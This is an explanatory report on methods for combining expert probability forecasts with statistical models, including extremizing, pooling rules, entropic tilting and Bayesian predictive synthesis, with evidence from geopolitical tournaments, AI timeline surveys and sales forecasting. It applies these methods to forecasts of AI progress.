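Two fairly confident experts may together justify more confidence than either has alone. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Two experts each see a different flip, and both flips are heads. Each expert should give heads a probability of 2/3 on the next flip, but someone who knows about both flips should give 3/4. If the experts had seen the same flip, the right answer would still be 2/3, which is the average of their forecasts. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) concludes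 more generally that the less the experts' information overlaps, the more their pooled forecast should be extremized.

Doubling the log-odds would give 80%, which is too high even when the flips are separate. The right multiplier is about 1.6. The flips are informative only as evidence about the coin's bias, so the second adds less than the first.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each rule is exactly right. The linear pool is right when the forecasts describe alternative cases and only one of them applies. For example, one expert might assume that chip supplies will keep growing and the other that they won't. The weights should then be the probabilities of those two cases. The logarithmic pool is right when both experts repeat the same evidence. Doubling the logarithmic pool's log-odds is right when two calibrated experts both started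 at a probability of 50% and then each saw evidence that is independent of the other's, given either outcome.

The starting probability matters a great deal. If it is π instead of 50%, the correct pooled odds are

*o*₁ × *o*₂ × (1 − π)/π.

For the forecasts of 10% and 60%, a starting probability of 50% gives the 14% found above, but a starting probability of 20% gives 40%. Starting from 10% gives 60%, because the first expert has learned nothing and only the second's evidence counts. Extremizing can therefore require raising a forecast that is below 50%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) accordingly define it as a move away from the base rate. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* proposes a way to estimate the forecasters' common starting point from a single question, but experts on an unprecedented AI milestone may not share a starting point.

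A panel forecasting AI probably doesn't meet most of the conditions for extremizing. Its members read the same benchmark results and company announcements, and much of their disagreement is about whether a trend they can all see will continue. That resembles the case of alternative assumptions, where the linear pool is the right method. Extremizing is easier to defend when panellists know different things, as when one is an engineer who has tested an unreleased model and another is a hospital manager who knows how long procurement takes.

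Extremizing, which moves a pooled forecast further from 50%, does the most harm when the forecasters share an error. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it later achieved. Doubling the log-odds would have cut that forecast to about 1 in 1,800.

### Evidence from the geopolitical tournaments

Most of the evidence for extremizing comes from the tournaments that IARPA ran between 2011 and 2015. They collected over a million forecasts of more than 500 events, according to Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019). In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain why the averaged forecasts from the first year were too cautious.

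One reason a pooled forecast can end up too close to 50% is random error near the ends of the scale. If the best possible forecast is 99%, a careless forecaster can be only one point too high but many points too low, so errors pull the average towards 50%. The median avoids this problem. The other reason applies to the median too. Forecasters who know they are missing information sensibly keep their answers closer to 50%, but the group as a whole has some of the information each member lacks.

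Baron and colleagues tested the idea on 80 questions with two possible outcomes. For each question, they split the forecasters into halves by self-rated expertise, then found the value of *a* that gave the best average Brier score.

| Forecasts pooled | Best *a* | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
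| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The results fit this explanation. The median needed less extremizing than the mean, and the more expert half of the forecasters, who presumably felt they were missing less information, needed less than the other half. At *a* = 2.43, an average forecast of 70% becomes 89%. The less expert half's average forecast was worse than the more expert half's before extremizing but better after it.

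These gains are somewhat overstated, because Baron and colleagues chose *a* on the same questions they used to score the result. They also left out a question that seemed misleading and whose average forecast was on the wrong side of 50%, so extremizing would have made it worse. The best value of *a* is also uncertain. Leaving out one question at a time typically moved it by only 0.03 to 0.09, but with about 80 questions that implies a standard error of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) also found that extremizing the average log-odds beat the common rules, using forecasts of 69 events from over 1,300 people.

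Later work on all four years of data shows that the benefit depends on who is forecasting. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) separates each rule's effects on random noise, systematic bias and the use of scattered information. For untrained people working alone, 30 days before the answer was known, a plain average of probabilities improved the typical individual's Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but lost about 0.02 of that by adding bias and discarding information. Averaging on a stretched scale much like log-odds avoided most of the loss. A more elaborate rule, which estimates how much of the disagreement comes from different information and usually extremizes accordingly, did better still. Prediction markets did best in the only year that allowed a fair comparison.

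By contrast, no rule was significantly better than a simple average for superforecasters, who worked in teams and shared what they knew. When a crowd consisted almost entirely of members of one team, the elaborate rule did worse than averaging on the stretched scale, because it treated leftover noise as private information. An AI panel that has been through a Delphi or IDEA discussion is much more like a team than a crowd of strangers, so its organiser has little reason to extremize.

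Satopää and colleagues also tested recalibration, which fits a correction to past questions. Like extremizing, it can make forecasts more or less extreme, but it can also move them all up or down. On questions not used for fitting, recalibration alone did about as well as more complicated versions that also gave extra weight to recent forecasts or accurate forecasters. But it sometimes added noise to the earliest forecasts, apparently because it had fitted chance patterns in the data. Even the earliest forecasts in this comparison were made only about 60 days before the outcome.

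Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI capabilities, so an organiser could reasonably publish a forecast recalibrated upwards alongside the original. But the geopolitical results don't justify replacing the original. The size of the correction would depend on two or three separate surprises, and it would move forecasts of public concern in the wrong direction.

### Pooling the AI researcher surveys

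AI Impacts' 2023 survey shows how much these choices matter for AI timelines. The original analysis fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that starts at zero, to each respondent's three pairs of probability and time, and then linearly pooled the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) repeated the analysis with different choices.

A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it generally can't match all three of a respondent's answers. The fit was acceptable for most respondents but terrible for some. For one person who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted probability was 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma with flexible curves that match all three answers. The pooled result barely changed, perhaps because the bad fits were a minority.

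Several other pooling rules failed on these data. Many respondents wrote 0% or 100%, and many fitted curves come so close to those values that a computer rounds to them, so under the logarithmic pool one extreme respondent could force the pooled probability to 0% or 100% at almost every date. The logarithmic pool is also undefined when one person says 0% and another says 100%. Adamczewski tried capping extreme probabilities first, but the result depended heavily on the cap. Averaging the years was no better, since on the question about automating every occupation, the mean answer for a 50% chance was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

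That left the linear pool and the median. Adamczewski chose the median, with "very low" confidence that it was an improvement, and also merged the answers about tasks and occupations.

| Event | Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | Gamma, linear pool | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Machines can do every occupation | Gamma, linear pool | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
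| Both, merged | Flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published analysis gave 2116, not 2110, as the median year for occupations.)

The headline year moved from 2047 to 2073, and most of that 26-year shift must come from merging the questions about tasks and occupations. Adamczewski notes that when the two questions are kept separate, the old and new methods give very similar median years. The pooling rule has a much larger effect on the spread. On each question, the median gives lower probabilities than the linear pool for early dates and higher ones for late dates. The gap between the 20% and 80% dates is 79 years for tasks and 792 for occupations under the linear pool, but only 55 years for the merged median. Merging two sets of answers that disagree should have widened the forecast, so the narrowing comes from using the median.

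Adamczewski merged the two questions because the gap between their answers seems to be an effect of wording, and because keeping them apart hasn't led people to report both. Of the first 20 papers Adamczewski checked that cite the survey, seven gave a date for either event, and six of those gave only the date for tasks. Still, 2073 is an average of two incompatible sets of answers, and a reader who sees only that date can't tell. Pooling also hides the gap between the two answer formats. For tasks, the median respondent put the 50% point 20 years away in the fixed-probabilities version and 40 in the fixed-years version. Publishing the separate figures beside the merged one would take a few lines.

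### Reporting the disagreement

For the occupations question, Adamczewski found that the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 formed two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. A median that falls between two clusters is close to almost nobody's forecast, and it can jump if a few people move from one cluster to the other. Adamczewski therefore shades the middle half of individual forecasts around the pooled curve. For 2048, where the pooled median is 20%, the middle half runs from 1% to 60%.

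Murphy and colleagues measure disagreement more formally in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. They fit a distribution to each expert's 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles and combine the distributions in a linear pool. The variance of the pool is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their means. In the earlier example of forecasts centred on 2028 and 2036, the average variance is 1 and the variance of the means is 16, so disagreement accounts for 94% of the total.

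Across the panel's questions, 49% of the variation comes from individual experts' own uncertainty and the rest from disagreement between experts. The split varies by question and date. For the share of US work hours that AI assists, individual uncertainty accounts for 65% of the variation in forecasts for 2025 and 53% in those for 2030. Both sources of variation grow for later dates, but disagreement grows faster.

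For 2030, the median expert's quartiles on that question are 9% and 28%, while the pooled distribution's are 7.3% and 34.6%. A typical expert's range therefore understates how uncertain the panel is as a whole.

The two kinds of variation also need different responses. If every expert gives the same wide range, asking more experts won't help much, and a planner has to prepare for the whole range. But when experts give narrow ranges that don't overlap, some of them must be badly wrong, and finding out why they disagree could improve the forecast. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, but a quarter of experts said 30% or less and another quarter said 81% or more. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution counts, the Brier score (lower is better) is 0.16 for the median, 0.49 for a forecast of 30% and 0.04 for a forecast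 of 81%, so taking the median lost information that the disagreement contained.

The even split between the two parts is an estimate. It relies on fitted curves beyond the 25% and 75% quantiles, where the experts gave no answers. It also depends on the ranges they did give, and if the experts are overconfident, their individual uncertainty should be larger than the panel's figures suggest. The linear pool partly compensates for this by including the disagreement between experts. But Murphy and colleagues warn that it isn't necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts, and cite a result by Ranjan and Gneiting that pooling well-calibrated forecasts this way produces a miscalibrated one. With overconfident experts, the extra width from pooling may be an advantage. An organiser can avoid relying on any single curve by publishing the pooled median with the middle half of the experts'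 medians and the range a typical expert gave.

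## Combining pooled judgment with a statistical model

Even after pooling, a panel's forecast can be years away from the trend line, as it was on the eight-hour question. There are five main ways to combine the two. They range from the simplest, which needs no record of past forecasts, to the most demanding, which needs dozens of resolved questions.

### Showing forecasters the model

The organiser can give panellists the model's forecast, with its data and assumptions, and let them adjust. Each panellist's answer then amounts to

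*final* = *own* + *a* × (*model* − *own*),

where *a* is the fraction of the gap that the panellist closes. Someone who expected a milestone in 2031, sees a trend line pointing to 2027 and answers 2030 has used an *a* of 0.25. The organiser pools the final answers in the usual way.

This lets panellists use knowledge that the model leaves out, but nobody chooses *a* deliberately. Panellists ignore the model if they distrust it and copy it if they trust it too much. *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting* lists getting this trust right among the field's unsolved problems. The revised answers can also look more certain than they should. If everyone moves halfway to the model's forecast, the spread of the panel's answers halves, even if the panellists have learned only what the model predicts.

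### Giving the model a weight

Alternatively, the organiser can keep the two forecasts apart and treat the model as one more member of the panel. In a panel the size of LEAP's, an equal share would give the model 0.3% of the weight. It makes more sense to pool the people first and then combine their forecast *p* with the model's forecast *m*:

*w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *p*.

Suppose both forecasts are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. If the errors have standard deviations σₘ and σₚ and correlation ρ, the weight that minimises the variance of the combined error is

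*w* = (σₚ² − ρσₘσₚ) / (σₘ² + σₚ² − 2ρσₘσₚ).

In a hypothetical case, the model typically misses a date by one year and the panel by two. If their errors are independent, the best weight for the model is 0.8. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the best weight for the model is 1, and the panel adds nothing.

| Correlation ρ | Model's best weight | Typical error with that weight | Typical error with equal weights |
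|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 years | 1.12 years |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.97 years | 1.22 years |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 years | 1.32 years |

A panel whose typical error is twice the model's is still worth including if its mistakes are different enough from the model's. The less accurate source adds nothing once the correlation between their errors, ρ, reaches the ratio of the smaller error to the larger, which is 1/2 here.

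Above that ratio the formula gives the panel a negative weight. At ρ = 0.8 the model gets 1.33 and the panel −0.33. The negative weight is mathematically sound because the panel then tends to miss in the same direction as the model but by more, so the gap between them indicates which way the model is wrong. But this works only if the organiser knows ρ precisely, so in practice it is safer to cap the model's weight at 1. A weight between 0 and 1 can't correct a bias that both sources share.

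### Double counting

A correlation of 0.5 could arise if the panellists all start from the published trend line and their pooled adjustment to it is pure noise with a typical size of 1.73 years. The variance of the panel's error is then 1 (from the model) + 3 (from the noise) = 4, so the panel typically misses by two years, and its error has a correlation of 0.5 with the model's. The panel's forecast should get no weight because it is the model's forecast with noise added.

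An organiser who assumed that the errors were independent would give the model a weight of 0.8 and expect the combined forecast to miss by 0.89 years. It would actually miss by 1.06 years, which is worse than using the model alone. The organiser would be double counting, because the same evidence enters once through the model and again through people who have read about it. This makes the forecast less accurate but also makes it seem more certain.

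To avoid double-counting the model, the organiser can collect judgments in two rounds. Panellists answer first without seeing the model, then again after seeing it. The organiser should use the first answers when combining judgments with the model by formula. The second answers already include the model, so the organiser can publish them as a separate forecast but shouldn't average them with the model again. Keeping both sets also lets the organiser estimate ρ and check whether seeing the model helped, once enough questions resolve.

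For AI this guard is only partial, because many experts will have seen METR's chart long before they take any survey. An organiser can ask panellists which published forecasts they relied on. It also helps to ask about things the trend line leaves out, such as the chance that a shortage of chips or money slows progress before 2030, because the panel is more likely to know something about them that the model doesn't include.

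### Using judgment as a prior

The third method uses the experts' judgment as the prior distribution for a quantity in the model, such as the number of times per year that time horizons will double, and then updates that prior on data by Bayes' rule. The organiser asks the experts for quantiles of the quantity and fits a curve to their answers. Each value's updated probability is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observed data if that value were true.

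If the prior is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the data alone give an estimate *x* with standard error *s*, the updated mean is

(μ/τ² + *x*/*s*²) / (1/τ² + 1/*s*²),

and the updated standard deviation is 1/√(1/τ² + 1/*s*²). Suppose experts expect two doublings a year, give or take 0.8, while the data suggest three, give or take 0.4. The updated estimate is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, give or take 0.36. The data receive a weight of 0.8, as the model did in the invented case, because one source is again twice as precise as the other and the calculation again assumes independent errors.

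Double counting is a particular danger here. If the experts arrived at three doublings, give or take 0.4, by reading the same chart, the update gives three doublings, give or take 0.28. The range shrinks by 29% even though no new information has been added. The cleanest solution is to record the experts' answers on a fixed date and update them only on data published afterwards. That discards some of the model's data, but the experts have presumably taken most of it into account already.

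Data barely change the estimates of some quantities. For example, if progress will eventually level off, early data provide little information about the ceiling, so the final estimate will be almost the same as the prior. An organiser should publish the prior next to the updated forecast so readers can see which parts come from evidence and which from opinion. The same method applies to a causal model, where experts might supply the rate at which firms adopt a new system.

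### Tilting the model towards the panel

Entropic tilting changes a model's distribution as little as possible to match certain features of the experts' forecasts. *Entropic Tilting of Forecasts to SPF Histograms* (Clark and Mertens, 2025) gives a simple example. Inflation is above 2% in 60% of a model's simulations, but the probability from a survey is 50%. The forecaster multiplies the weight of every simulation above 2% by 5/6 and the weight of the others by 5/4. Each group then has half the total weight, and the shape of the distribution on each side of 2% is unchanged.

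Tallman and West (2022), in *On Entropic Tilting and Predictive Conditioning*, set out the general method. Each expert statement becomes a required average of some function *s*(*y*) of the outcome. For a mean, *s*(*y*) is simply *y*. For the probability of staying below eight hours, it is 1 if the outcome is below eight hours and 0 otherwise. Among all the distributions *f* that satisfy the requirements, the method picks the one with the smallest relative entropy from the model's distribution *p*,

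∫ *f*(*y*) ln(*f*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)) d*y*,

which is the measure of distance that Cooke's calibration score also uses. When a solution exists, it has the form

*f*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*) × exp(λ₁*s*₁(*y*) + λ₂*s*₂(*y*) + …).

In practice, the forecaster simulates the model thousands of times, finds the values of λ that satisfy the requirements, and uses them to reweight the simulations. The experts don't have to supply a full distribution. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025) uses tilting when only a mean, a median or a few percentiles are available, which is what most AI panels provide.

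Unlike averaging, tilting completely replaces the model's answer with the experts' on the points they have forecast. If the model's distribution is a bell curve and the experts give only a mean, tilting moves the curve to that mean and leaves its width unchanged. It is therefore most useful when the experts are trustworthy on a few quantities and the model is needed for the rest. Tallman and Zaman (2020), in *Combining survey long-run forecasts and nowcasts with BVAR forecasts using relative entropy*, used surveys for the nearest and furthest dates and a model for the path between them. An organiser who only partly trusts the panel could tilt to a weighted average of the panel's and the model's forecasts.

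Clark and Mertens tested the method on the US economy. Their model was a vector autoregression, which forecasts several variables from the recent history of all of them. The judgment came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia whose participants assign probabilities to ranges of growth, unemployment and inflation. The table shows the typical error of the tilted forecasts from 1996 to 2025 divided by that of the untilted model, so values below 1 are improvements.

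| Quarters ahead | GDP growth | Unemployment | Inflation | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The large gains for the current quarter are probably due in large part to timing, because the model's data end with the previous quarter and the economists have already seen some of the current quarter's news. The improvement of about 8% for interest rates came entirely from the way they move with the other variables in the model, since the survey doesn't ask for probabilities of interest rates. That improvement was statistically significant for forecasts two or more quarters ahead, unlike the larger gains for unemployment.

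Almost all of the benefit came from two periods, the Great Recession and the pandemic. In early 2009 the survey gave an 89% chance that GDP would fall that year, while the model's forecast was much more optimistic. Tilting corrected the growth forecast and raised the unemployment forecast, even though the survey wasn't yet publishing probabilities for unemployment. In calmer times the judgment didn't help, and from about 2014 until the pandemic the untilted model was, on balance, slightly more accurate. Ganics and Odendahl (2019) found that tilting to a survey also significantly improved a euro-area model whose growth forecasts had been too optimistic after the financial crisis.

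This suggests that judgment is most valuable when conditions have changed and the model's data don't yet show it, which is encouraging for combining an expert panel with an AI trend line. But the economists in 2009 were describing a recession that had already begun, whereas AI experts who forecast a slowdown in 2028 are predicting a break in the trend that nobody can yet observe. The economic results provide little evidence about whether people can do that.

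The benefit of tilting depends on how much detail the experts are asked to give about their forecasts. When Clark and Mertens tilted only to the survey's medians, the gains were smaller and some forecasts got worse. Tilting to the 15%, 50% and 85% quantiles recovered most of the benefit. Krüger, Clark and Ravazzolo (2017), in *Using Entropic Tilting to Combine BVAR Forecasts With External Nowcasts*, likewise found that matching the variance of short-term forecasts as well as the mean slightly improved the forecast distributions. However, if the experts' ranges are too narrow, matching them makes the model overconfident too.

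Tilting fails when experts consider something likely that the model never produces. Clark and Mertens had 250,000 simulations, but eight questions with ten ranges each create 100 million possible combinations, so most combinations contain no simulations. They added a tiny weight to every combination when calculating the new weights, then used only the combinations that the model had produced. This is reasonable when combinations are empty only because there were too few simulations. But if an AI model allows only exponential growth, no reweighting of its simulations can match experts who give a 25% chance that progress stalls.

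Tallman and West offer a useful warning sign, the effective sample size, which is 1/Σ*w*ᵢ² for simulations with weights *w*ᵢ that sum to one. In the inflation example, 1,000 simulations still have an effective sample size of 960 after tilting. If the model gave an event 5% and the experts gave it 50%, it would be only 190. A number that low means the experts and the model disagree fundamentally, and it would be better to find out why than to force them to agree. Tilting can also produce a distribution that has several peaks or collapses onto a few values. *A robust approach to tilting* (Montes-Galdón, Paredes and Wolf, 2026) avoids both problems by restricting the result to a family of smooth, possibly lopsided curves.

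### Learning each source's bias from its record

Bayesian predictive synthesis treats each forecast as data about the outcome, with its own bias and its own overlap with the other forecasts. McAlinn and West (2016), in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting*, start from the formula

*p*(*y* | all forecasts) = ∫ α(*y* | *x*₁, …, *x*ⱼ) × *h*₁(*x*₁) × … × *h*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) d*x*₁ … d*x*ⱼ.

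Here *h*₁ to *h*ⱼ are the distributions that the *J* sources supply. The function α describes what the organiser would believe about *y* if the sources had given the exact predictions *x*₁ to *x*ⱼ. The theory doesn't say what α should be, but the usual choice is a regression:

*y* = θ₀ + θ₁*x*₁ + … + θⱼ*x*ⱼ + error.

Chernis, Hauzenberger and colleagues (2023) explain the procedure in *Predictive Density Combination Using a Tree-Based Synthesis Function*. A computer draws a value from each source's past forecast distributions, then uses these draws as the explanatory variables in a regression that predicts the actual outcomes. It repeats this thousands of times and usually lets the coefficients change over time, so a source can gain or lose influence.

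The coefficients don't have to lie between 0 and 1 or add up to 1, and the intercept θ₀ can correct an error that every source shares. If an AI trend model and a panel both forecast one doubling too few every year, their average is also one doubling short, but the fitted intercept can add the missing doubling. The regression also limits double counting, because two sources that always move together contribute little more than one of them would alone. Both features are useful for forecasting AI, where most forecasters have been too low and have read the same charts.

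McAlinn and West applied the method to US inflation from 1990 to 2014, using it to combine forecasts from four simple statistical models. One quarter ahead, its mean squared error was 0.0512, against 0.0575 for an equal-weight linear pool and 0.0598 for the best single model. Its typical error was about 6% smaller than the linear pool's one quarter ahead and about 7% smaller one year ahead. These gains are modest and may be slightly overstated, because McAlinn and West chose some of the method's settings after seeing which ones forecast well. They report that similar settings led to the same conclusions.

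Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, tested the method on human forecasts of euro-area inflation. The forecasts came from the 16 most regular participants in the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, with 42 quarters for training and 57 for testing. Predictive synthesis had a typical error 7% to 8% smaller than equal weights. A simpler scheme, which weighted each forecaster by the inverse of their past squared errors, did 13% worse than equal weights. Predictive synthesis also gave the actual outcomes about 1.8 times as much probability per quarter as equal weights did, on geometric average. But most of the advantage came from the pandemic and the inflation surge that followed, so a different crisis might have produced a different result. In the years before the pandemic, the method had done worse than equal weights.

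Johnson and colleagues also solve the problem of missed surveys, which every standing panel has. If a pessimist skips a round, the plain average rises even though nobody has changed their mind. Their method uses the answers of those who did respond to estimate what the absent forecaster would have said, and widens the combined range to reflect the missing information. If the absentee usually agrees with one other panellist, that panellist takes over most of the absentee's influence. LEAP could use the same idea, but it would first need to repeat the same question in several surveys to estimate who usually agrees with whom.

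The method's main weakness is that it needs a lot of data. McAlinn and West calibrated it on 51 quarters before the test began. They also found that a version trained on forecasts one quarter ahead did poorly when extended to a year, mostly because its ranges were too narrow, while a version trained on one-year forecasts did well. To combine five-year AI forecasts this way, an organiser would need dozens of earlier five-year forecasts with known outcomes, and no such record exists. Simplicity seems to help even when data are plentiful. Chernis and colleagues used decision trees to vary the weights with economic conditions, and the versions with a single tree, whose weights rarely changed, performed best.

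### Choosing by the number of resolved questions

Estimating a weight from past results adds error. If errors are normally distributed and the weight is estimated from *n* unrelated resolved questions, the variance of the combined forecast's error is 1 + 1/(*n* − 2) times what it would be with the ideal weight. If one source typically misses by one year and the other by two, with independent errors, an estimated weight beats equal weights after four questions. But if they miss by 1 and 1.2 years, the ideal weight on the more accurate source is 0.59, so close to equal that an estimated weight needs about 32 questions to beat equal weights. Each additional source adds another weight to estimate, which requires more questions. This helps explain why the inverse-error weights did so badly with 16 forecasters.

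The cut-offs below are rules of thumb based on these calculations and on the amounts of data in the economic studies.

| Unrelated resolved questions of the same kind | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| None | Equal weights for the panel's first answers and the model. Use an expert prior if there is a data series to update it on, or tilting if the panel is trustworthy on a few quantities |
| Up to about 10 | Equal or fixed weights, unless one source's errors are at least twice the other's |
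| About 10 to 40 | An estimated weight, moved halfway back towards equal |
| More than 40, all at the same horizon | Bayesian predictive synthesis, if it beats equal weights on held-out questions |

Most forecasts about AI belong in the first two rows. Even 30 resolved questions may count as far fewer, because their answers are closely related.

Equal weights are a sensible default because they limit the error when nobody knows which source is better. If both forecasts are unbiased, the typical error of their equal-weight average can't exceed the average of their typical errors, whatever the correlation. In the invented case that limit is 1.5 years, while an organiser who relied on the wrong source would typically miss by two years. An organiser may have good reason to use unequal weights, such as giving the model more weight for forecasts of the next six months, or less after a change in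 the benchmark behind it. The organiser should then set the weights and publish the reason before any questions resolve.

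## How combined forecasts have performed and failed

Most of the evidence on whether hybrid forecasts work comes from outside AI, where questions resolve within weeks or months and researchers can compare a combined forecast with its parts. In one of the largest trials, part of IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, 1,085 people forecast 398 questions from April to November 2019, on subjects such as exchange rates, elections, flu cases and battle deaths. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) compares SAGE, a system entered in the competition, with a control group that had neither models nor charts of past data.

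SAGE's best official forecast had a Brier score of 0.3065, against 0.3398 for the control group's best. (This version of the score runs from 0 to 2, so answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.) The 9.8% reduction matches the 10% gain that IARPA reports. Very little of this gain came from adding the machine models to the pool.

### Where SAGE's gain came from

The participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts. The control group had 538 people and SAGE had 547. SAGE also generated its own forecasts, mostly by extrapolating data series. In the best version, a model's forecast had the same weight as eight average forecasters on questions with a suitable data series, and the same weight as four on other questions.

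The designers later reran the pooling with different ingredients to see which had mattered.

| What SAGE's rule pooled | Gain over the best control forecast | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| The control group's forecasts | 0.010 | 31% |
| Both groups' forecasts | 0.032 | 97% |
| Both groups' forecasts and the models | 0.033 | 100% |

The first row uses only the control group's own forecasts, so a better pooling rule explains almost a third of the gain. SAGE's rule differed mainly in extremizing less, especially early in the season. The second row doubles the number of forecasters. Many of the added forecasters had seen model forecasts, so the models may have helped indirectly, but this calculation can't separate their influence from the benefit of a larger crowd. Adding the models' own forecasts to the pool accounted for only the last 3% of the gain.

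The models were more useful on the questions for which SAGE's strongest model was available. On those questions, the pooled forecasts of people who could see a model's forecast scored 6% better than those of people who couldn't, and adding models to the pool improved the score by 2% to 3%. Neither effect was statistically significant on its own. Only about 45% of all the questions had an obvious data series, which helps explain why the models improved the overall score so little.

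Models also helped when forecasters were scarce. When the designers removed random groups of forecasters, pools that included models lost less accuracy than pools without them. That is encouraging for AI forecasting, where a few busy experts have to cover many questions.

### What people did with the models

SAGE randomly divided its own participants into three groups. The table gives their standardised Brier scores, where zero is average for a question and lower is better. The 25th percentile is the cutoff for the most accurate quarter.

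| What participants saw | Median | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| The question only (control group) | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Past data and news | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Past data, news and a model's forecast | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| The same, with models they could adjust | −0.196 | −0.508 |

The median forecaster who saw a model's forecast did worse than the median forecaster in the control group. The most accurate quarter of those who saw one did better than their counterparts in the control group. On questions with a chart, skilled forecasters who saw a model's forecast scored −0.618, compared with −0.545 for the control group (lower is better). The designers concluded that using a model well takes skill. That is plausible, but scores also varied most in the group that saw a single model's forecast, and a wider spread makes the best quarter look better and the worst quarter look worse.

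SAGE made its models adjustable to overcome people's tendency to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than an algorithm's. Earlier experiments had suggested that people accept an algorithm more easily if they can change it a little, but SAGE's participants hardly used the controls. Half an hour of training in probability and in how to weigh a model against one's own knowledge seems to have helped more. Trained participants were about half a standard deviation more accurate than untrained ones.

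Simple models beat complex ones. The best of 28 candidate models averaged two standard methods that forecast a series from its own past. It slightly beat a method that had come second in a major forecasting competition, and clearly beat a neural network. It also beat the average person, but was slightly worse than the best pooled forecast from people who had seen no model forecasts, partly because a few of its forecasts were very inaccurate.

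The model and that pool did well on different questions, and the correlation between their Brier scores was about 0.3. Brier scores are squared errors, whereas the ρ in the earlier formulas is the correlation between the errors themselves. If the errors were bell-shaped, ρ would be about 0.55, which is low enough that averaging could still help.

Learning the best weights was much harder. At the start no questions had resolved, so the designers set the weights from older data, and the ranking of the models took months to settle. Even at the end, they found no clear feature of a question that predicted whether the model or the crowd would do better. They also trained a classifier to spot model forecasts worse than an even split between the possible answers. Given one such forecast and one acceptable forecast, it would pick out the bad one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If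 398 questions were barely enough for that, a panel forecasting AI with a few dozen related questions is unlikely to learn when to trust its model.

Most of the bad model forecasts came from bad data, including series whose publishers had revised past values. The designers wished they had covered fewer questions and checked the data more carefully.

### Managers who adjust a computer's forecast

Many companies use a simpler hybrid every week. Software forecasts the sales of each product, and staff revise the forecast if they know of a promotion, a price change or hot weather. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. On average, the revisions improved accuracy at three of the four companies. Large revisions tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced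 it. Upward revisions were much less likely to help than downward ones.

The working-paper version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), reports that staff at the manufacturers revised between 61% and 92% of the forecasts. When they made a small upward revision, sales exceeded the computer's forecast only 55% of the time, compared with 74% for large upward revisions. People seem to find it hard to resist making adjustments. In an experiment by Lim and O'Connor that Fildes and colleagues cite, participants kept adjusting forecasts even when a display showed that this was costing them money.

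At the retailer, upward revisions doubled the typical error, from 21% to 43%, and half of them went in the wrong direction. Optimism about promotions probably explains some of this, but the staff also confused the amount they expected to sell with the amount they wanted in stock. People forecasting AI progress could make a similar mistake. Someone who thinks preparing too late is worse than preparing too early may give the date they want to be ready by instead of the date they expect.

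The retailer's software also forecast poorly. For the products whose forecasts staff revised downward, the software's typical error was 25.0%, and the revisions reduced it to 20.9%. Using the previous week's sales as the forecast would have reduced it to 14.7%. Staff revised in the right direction about 80% of the time, but they started from inaccurate forecasts and often changed them too little.

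Fildes and colleagues then tested several remedies on later data. The best was a correction fitted to past forecasts:

*outcome* = λ₁ × *computer's forecast* + λ₂ × *adjustment* + error.

If λ₁ is 1, λ₂ is the share of the adjustment worth keeping. A value of 0 means the adjustments are useless, 0.5 means they are twice as large as they should be, and 1.5 means they are too small. Fildes and colleagues estimated the coefficients separately for upward and downward adjustments. The table shows the average percentage error on the later data.

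| Adjustments | Computer alone | With adjustment | With fitted correction | Smallest half of adjustments removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 32.3% | 42.5% | 32.9% | 45.1% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 52.6% | 29.8% | 28.6% | 36.0% |
| Retailer, upward | 30.3% | 47.7% | 27.4% | 47.3% |
| Retailer, downward | 35.2% | 23.6% | 18.9% | 27.0% |

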